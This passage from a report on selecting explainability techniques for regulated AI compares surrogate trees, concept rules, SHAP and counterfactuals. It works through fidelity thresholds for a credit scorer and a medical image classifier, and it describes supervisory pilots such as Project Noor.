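Neither paper rates gradient-based analysis (SHAP does not use gradients) or rules that use named concepts, so a hospital choosing between integrated gradients and concept rules would find neither in the rankings.

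Another option is to ask the people who will use the explanations. In *A context-aware decision support system for selecting explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Reis, Gonçalves and colleagues (2025) rank methods by users' ratings of trust and satisfaction, taking the users' expertise into account. They tried this with staff at a large automotive electronics company, on a real demand-forecasting problem. Their approach can show which explanation staff prefer, but it would be risky for a regulated decision, because people in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment most trusted the rules that hid the use of race.

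### Minimum requirements first, preferences second

A safer procedure treats some criteria as tests that a technique has to pass and compares only the techniques that pass them.

1. List every explanation the organisation has to give, with its recipient, its scope and when it is due.
2. For each explanation, remove techniques with the wrong scope.
3. Remove techniques that need more access than the organisation has.
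4. Set minimum figures for fidelity, both overall and by group, and for stability. Do this before measuring anything.
5. Extract the rules or compute the attributions, test them, and remove whatever fails.
6. Choose among the rest by readability for the recipient, ease of audit and validation cost.

The steps that take the least work come first. A firm can complete the first three with a list of duties and the vendor's contract, but step 5 may take weeks.

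*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) is a useful starting point for the second and third steps. It matches techniques to four groups: developers, operators such as doctors and bankers, validators such as auditors, and the people affected. Dhar, Brandl and colleagues judge that surrogates and gradient-based attributions suit developers and validators best, while counterfactuals, which state a change that would have altered the outcome, suit every group except developers. They did not test these matches, and they wrote mainly about models that process text.

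Stan and colleagues recommend extraction when an organisation needs reasons it can document without retraining the model. They warn that the extracted rules may drift from the model over time, so the minimum figures must be met at the start and after each update.

The minimum for fidelity has to allow some error. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a regulation can't sensibly demand full explainability without stating how much error it accepts. A firm's own policy can run into the same problem. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues mention research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules. Among the banded trees described earlier for the example scorer, the largest with at most seven leaves has six leaves and 94.4% fidelity. A policy that required at most seven rules and at least 95% fidelity would exclude all of these trees.

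If the minimum is 95%, a technique at 94.9% fails and one at 95.1% passes, although the difference may be chance. The firm can reduce this problem by requiring the lower end of the margin of error to exceed the minimum. In a group of 300 applicants, a measured fidelity of 94% is enough to show that true fidelity is at least 90%, but 92% is not. Someone also has to justify the minimum, as they would a weight. But a supervisor can discuss "at least 90% for every group" directly, whereas a weight of 0.33 for robustness doesn't show how many applicants get a wrong reason.

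If no technique passes, the firm can allow a longer tree, negotiate more access to the model, restrict its use, or reconsider whether to keep it.

### A credit scorer on tabular data

Suppose the example scorer comes from a vendor, and the lender can only submit applications and receive scores. The lender needs a description of the whole model for its validators, a principal reason for each refusal, and an answer for applicants who dispute a decision.

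Concept rules fail the access test because the lender can't read activations. The lender wouldn't need them anyway, since its inputs already have names. It could approximate gradients with extra queries, but for a weighted sum, SHAP gives the same attributions as a gradient method. That leaves surrogate trees, SHAP and counterfactuals.

The lender requires the description of the whole model to have 95% fidelity overall, 90% for applicants with high x2, and 90% for applicants near the approval threshold.

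| Leaves | All applicants | x2 above 0.8 | Scores from 0.45 to 0.55 | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 56.3% | No |
| 8 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 75.0% | No |
| 16 | 97.9% | 98.0% | 87.5% | No |
| 20 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 90.0% | Yes |

The eight-leaf tree would have passed if the lender had set only an overall minimum. A tree with k bands and at least eight leaves disagrees with the scorer on 1/k of the applicants near the threshold, so the lender needs ten bands, which means 20 leaves. These figures are exact, but a lender with a real model would have only estimates and would need a somewhat larger tree to be confident of passing.

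The lender would then repeat the extraction on new samples. If the thresholds moved beyond its preset limit, it would try a larger sample before another technique, since larger samples made Bastani and colleagues' trees more stable. It would consider readability only at the end. A 34-leaf tree would also pass, but validators can check 20 rules faster.

Twenty rules would be too many to give a refused applicant, and some of their thresholds would be wrong for her. The lender therefore uses SHAP, with the average applicant as the baseline, to find the reasons it gives in its notices. SHAP gives x1 as the principal reason for the applicant at (0.4, 0.6). The lender can confirm this with two queries. Raising her x1 to the average of 0.5 gives a score of 0.54 and an approval, while lowering her x2 to its average of 0.5 gives 0.44, so her x2 was helping her.

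### Counterfactual explanations for disputes

A counterfactual explanation states the smallest change to the inputs that would have altered the outcome. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough. The Court of Justice suggested something close to this kind of explanation for credit decisions.

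The lender can find one using only queries to the model. To find how far the applicant at (0.4, 0.6) would have to raise x1, the lender tries the midpoint between 0.4 and 1, keeps the half in which the decision changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the threshold of 0.433 to within 0.001. This works if the decision changes only once between 0.4 and 1, which the lender has to check for a more complicated model.

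Which change is smallest depends on how the lender measures distance. The applicant could raise x1 by 0.033 or x2 by 0.05. By straight-line distance, the smallest change is to raise x1 by 0.023 and x2 by 0.015, for a distance of 0.028. If the lender adds up the changes instead, raising x1 alone is the smallest, because the combined change totals 0.038. If x1 were the length of her credit history, she could do little to raise it soon, and the only useful advice would be to raise x2. The lender therefore has to decide which features an applicant can change, and tell her about more than one option.

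A counterfactual also differs from a principal reason. "You would have been approved with an x2 of 0.65" is true, but the applicant's x2 was already above average and did not cause the refusal in the sense Regulation B's examples use. A lender that gave this counterfactual as the reason in a refusal notice would mislead her.

Counterfactual software for models with many features usually searches from random starting points. Sovrano and colleagues give DiCE, a widely used counterfactual program, 5 out of 5 for naming only features that matter but 1 for stability, because its results change between runs. Their formula gives DiCE 0.67 for Article 86, the same as RuleSHAP. Mestre and colleagues rate counterfactuals 5 for both comprehensibility and actionability but only 2 for auditability. The lender can improve auditability by recording the random seed, the distance measure and the features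 it allowed to change, and by rerunning the model on every counterfactual before sending it.

The statement applies only to the model version that made the decision. If the lender has since retrained its model, an applicant who makes the suggested change may still be refused, so the letter should describe what would have happened rather than promise approval.

### A medical image classifier

The hospital's skin-lesion network is already approved. Dermatologists need to know why it recommends a referral for a particular patient, and the technical file must include a general description. A surrogate tree over pixels would fail on readability. If the manufacturer lets the hospital's analysts read activations and gradients, concept rules and attribution maps both pass the access test.

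The hospital requires the concept rules to match the network on 95% of all lesions and 90% of each kind. The three probes from earlier have accuracies of 95% for an irregular border, 92% for uneven colour and 90% for a large diameter. We again assume that their errors are independent and that the network refers exactly those lesions with at least two of the three concepts.

| Concepts present | Rules match the network |
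|---|---|
| All three, or none | 98.4% |
| Border and colour, or diameter alone | 88.6% |
| Border and diameter, or colour alone | 86.6% |
| Colour and diameter, or border alone | 83.6% |

If 80% of lesions have all three concepts or none, and the rest are split evenly among the mixed kinds (those with one or two concepts), overall fidelity is 96.0%. The rules meet the overall minimum but fail for every mixed kind, and dermatologists are most likely to want an explanation for those lesions.

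The hospital should spend its labelling budget on colour and diameter, because fidelity for the mixed kinds would be 90.7% if all three probes were 95% accurate. It should then repeat the extraction with a new set of labelled photographs and check that this produces the same rule. It also has to alter each concept to check that the network uses it.

Attribution maps can't replace the rules here, but they can show an analyst that the network responds to something outside the lesion, such as a ruler. The analyst can then crop the ruler out and rerun the network. The hospital would keep the maps for its own analysts unless a test showed that they help dermatologists catch wrong referrals.

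If the manufacturer lets the hospital only query the network, the hospital can ask dermatologists to label the concepts in a set of photographs, then fit rules that link those labels to the network's outputs. These rules show which lesions the network tends to refer, but they give no evidence that it has detected an irregular border. They may therefore be suitable for the technical file, with that limit stated, but not for explaining decisions about individual patients.

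### The three families compared

In the table, "measured" marks a result from an experiment or survey of users, "judged" marks an assessment without a direct test, and "by design" marks something that follows from how the technique works.

| Criterion | Surrogate trees | Rules over named concepts | Gradient-based analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | By design: whole model, and one decision through its path | By design: whole model, and one decision through its rule | By design: one decision |
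| Access | By design: queries | By design: activations, plus concept labels | By design: the network, or an interface that returns gradients |
| Fidelity | Measured: 86% to 96% for TREPAN on four problems | Measured: 74% on birds, 99% to 100% on simple shapes | By design: none until an analyst turns attributions into rules |
| Internal fidelity | Judged: doubtful when inputs are correlated | Judged: doubtful until someone alters the concepts | Measured: attributions depend on the weights, but integrated gradients predict the effect of small changes little better than chance |
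| Stability | Measured: 67% of splits matched between extractions in one test | Judged: depends on the labels and probes | By design: repeatable for a fixed model, case, baseline and number of points |
| Readability | Judged: good when small | Measured: each invented concept added about 6 seconds. Judged: better with familiar concepts | Judged: easy to look at, hard to apply to a new case |
| Auditability | Judged: high, if the firm keeps the sample and seed | Judged: high, if it also keeps the labels and probes | Judged: moderate, since a reviewer can recompute each result but has no rule to test |
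| Modular audit | By design: by branch, though branches share splits | By design: concept predictors first, then rules | By design: not one attribution at a time |
| Validation cost | Judged: low at first, then a review for each release | Judged: high at first because of labelling, then lower | Judged: low at first, then rises with the number of cases |

The measured entries come from different models and datasets, so 74% on birds and 94% on heart disease do not show that trees are more faithful than concept rules. No experiment in the table compares all three families on the same model. The entries for auditability and validation cost are all judgements, although a regulated firm will probably spend most of its time on these criteria.

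### Using several techniques together

The credit lender above ended up with three techniques because it had three different duties. Mestre and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement for the fraud system:

- SHAP attributions for every decision, so that analysts can see what raised a score;
- counterfactuals only for customers who have received an adverse decision and want to know what would change it;
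- rule extraction at regular intervals, for compliance staff and documentation.

Sovrano and colleagues give much the same advice for the AI Act. They suggest using SHAP or RuleSHAP as the main evidence for risk management and a tree or rule set as a summary for the technical file.

The techniques will sometimes disagree, so the lender has to decide in advance which one prevails. For the applicant at (0.4, 0.6), SHAP attributes the refusal to x1. The 20-leaf tree also refuses her, but it puts the x1 threshold at 0.467 for her band of x2 (0.5 to 0.6). Someone who relied on the tree would tell her to raise x1 by 0.067, twice the increase she needs. The counterfactual gives the correct threshold, 0.433, because it comes from querying the model. A query should therefore override the tree for any statement about a single applicant. The lender should also log each conflict, since a cluster of them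 shows where the tree needs another split.

Combining techniques adds work because each one needs its own records, tests and reviewers, and a change to the model may affect all of them. Fraud adds a further difficulty because fraudsters change their behaviour once a system starts to catch them. Mestre and colleagues acknowledge that this can make both attribution summaries and extracted rules out of date, and that their scores do not account for it.

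Their fraud case and an earlier one on staff turnover led to similar recommendations, which they also take as early evidence that the arrangement suits other automated decisions on tabular data. This evidence is weak because both cases use the same ratings for each technique, which made similar recommendations likely.

### Deployments, pilots and proposals

There is little evidence of which techniques firms use in practice, and most of it concerns single techniques. The British survey mentioned earlier found that feature importance and SHAP were the most common. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite a 2023 European Banking Authority report in which banks listed counterfactuals among the methods they use to explain machine learning, and note that the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo has used machine learning to calculate its regulatory capital for credit risk. This shows that a bank can use an advanced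 model in a closely supervised area, but not how the bank explains it.

The combined arrangements are still proposals. Mestre and colleagues score a representative profile of a fraud system, not one in use at a particular bank, and they have not tested their recommendation with analysts or compliance officers. The selection tool Vlases and Morrison propose exists only as a design example for medical imaging.

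The main supervisory pilot is Project Noor, run by the Hong Kong centre of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks. Its first partners were the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. According to BIS's *Project Noor* (2025), the aim is to build a prototype that supervisors can use to check a bank's model for transparency, fairness and robustness. Banks remain responsible for explaining their models, and the project is not meant to set standards.

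Noor may be intended for a wider range of users than that description suggests. HKMA's *Opening Remarks at GenA.I. Symposium* (2025) call it an "A.I. model auditing prototype" that will help banks as well as regulators, and HKMA's *Keynote Address at the Hong Kong FinTech Week 2025* (2025) also presents it as a tool for both. If banks and supervisors used the same tool, they could compare results more easily, but they would also both miss any problems it failed to detect.

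At the launch, the partners planned to work with the banking industry for 12 months, according to Central Banking's *Supervisors to work with tech sector on AI transparency project*. The Saudi Central Bank has since joined. The Standard's *HKMA launches agentic finance panel and AI project Noor as green investments* gives the prototype's release date as "early next year". That is probably early 2027, because the article covers the same plans for AI agents in finance as The Standard's *HKMA unveils four key areas of fintech initiatives* (2026).

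The BIS says that Noor will show which factors influenced a decision and how sensitive the decision is to change. This sounds more like attributions and counterfactuals than extracted rules, although the project's public description names no techniques. A bank can't use Noor as a benchmark for choosing a technique until the partners release the prototype and its test results.
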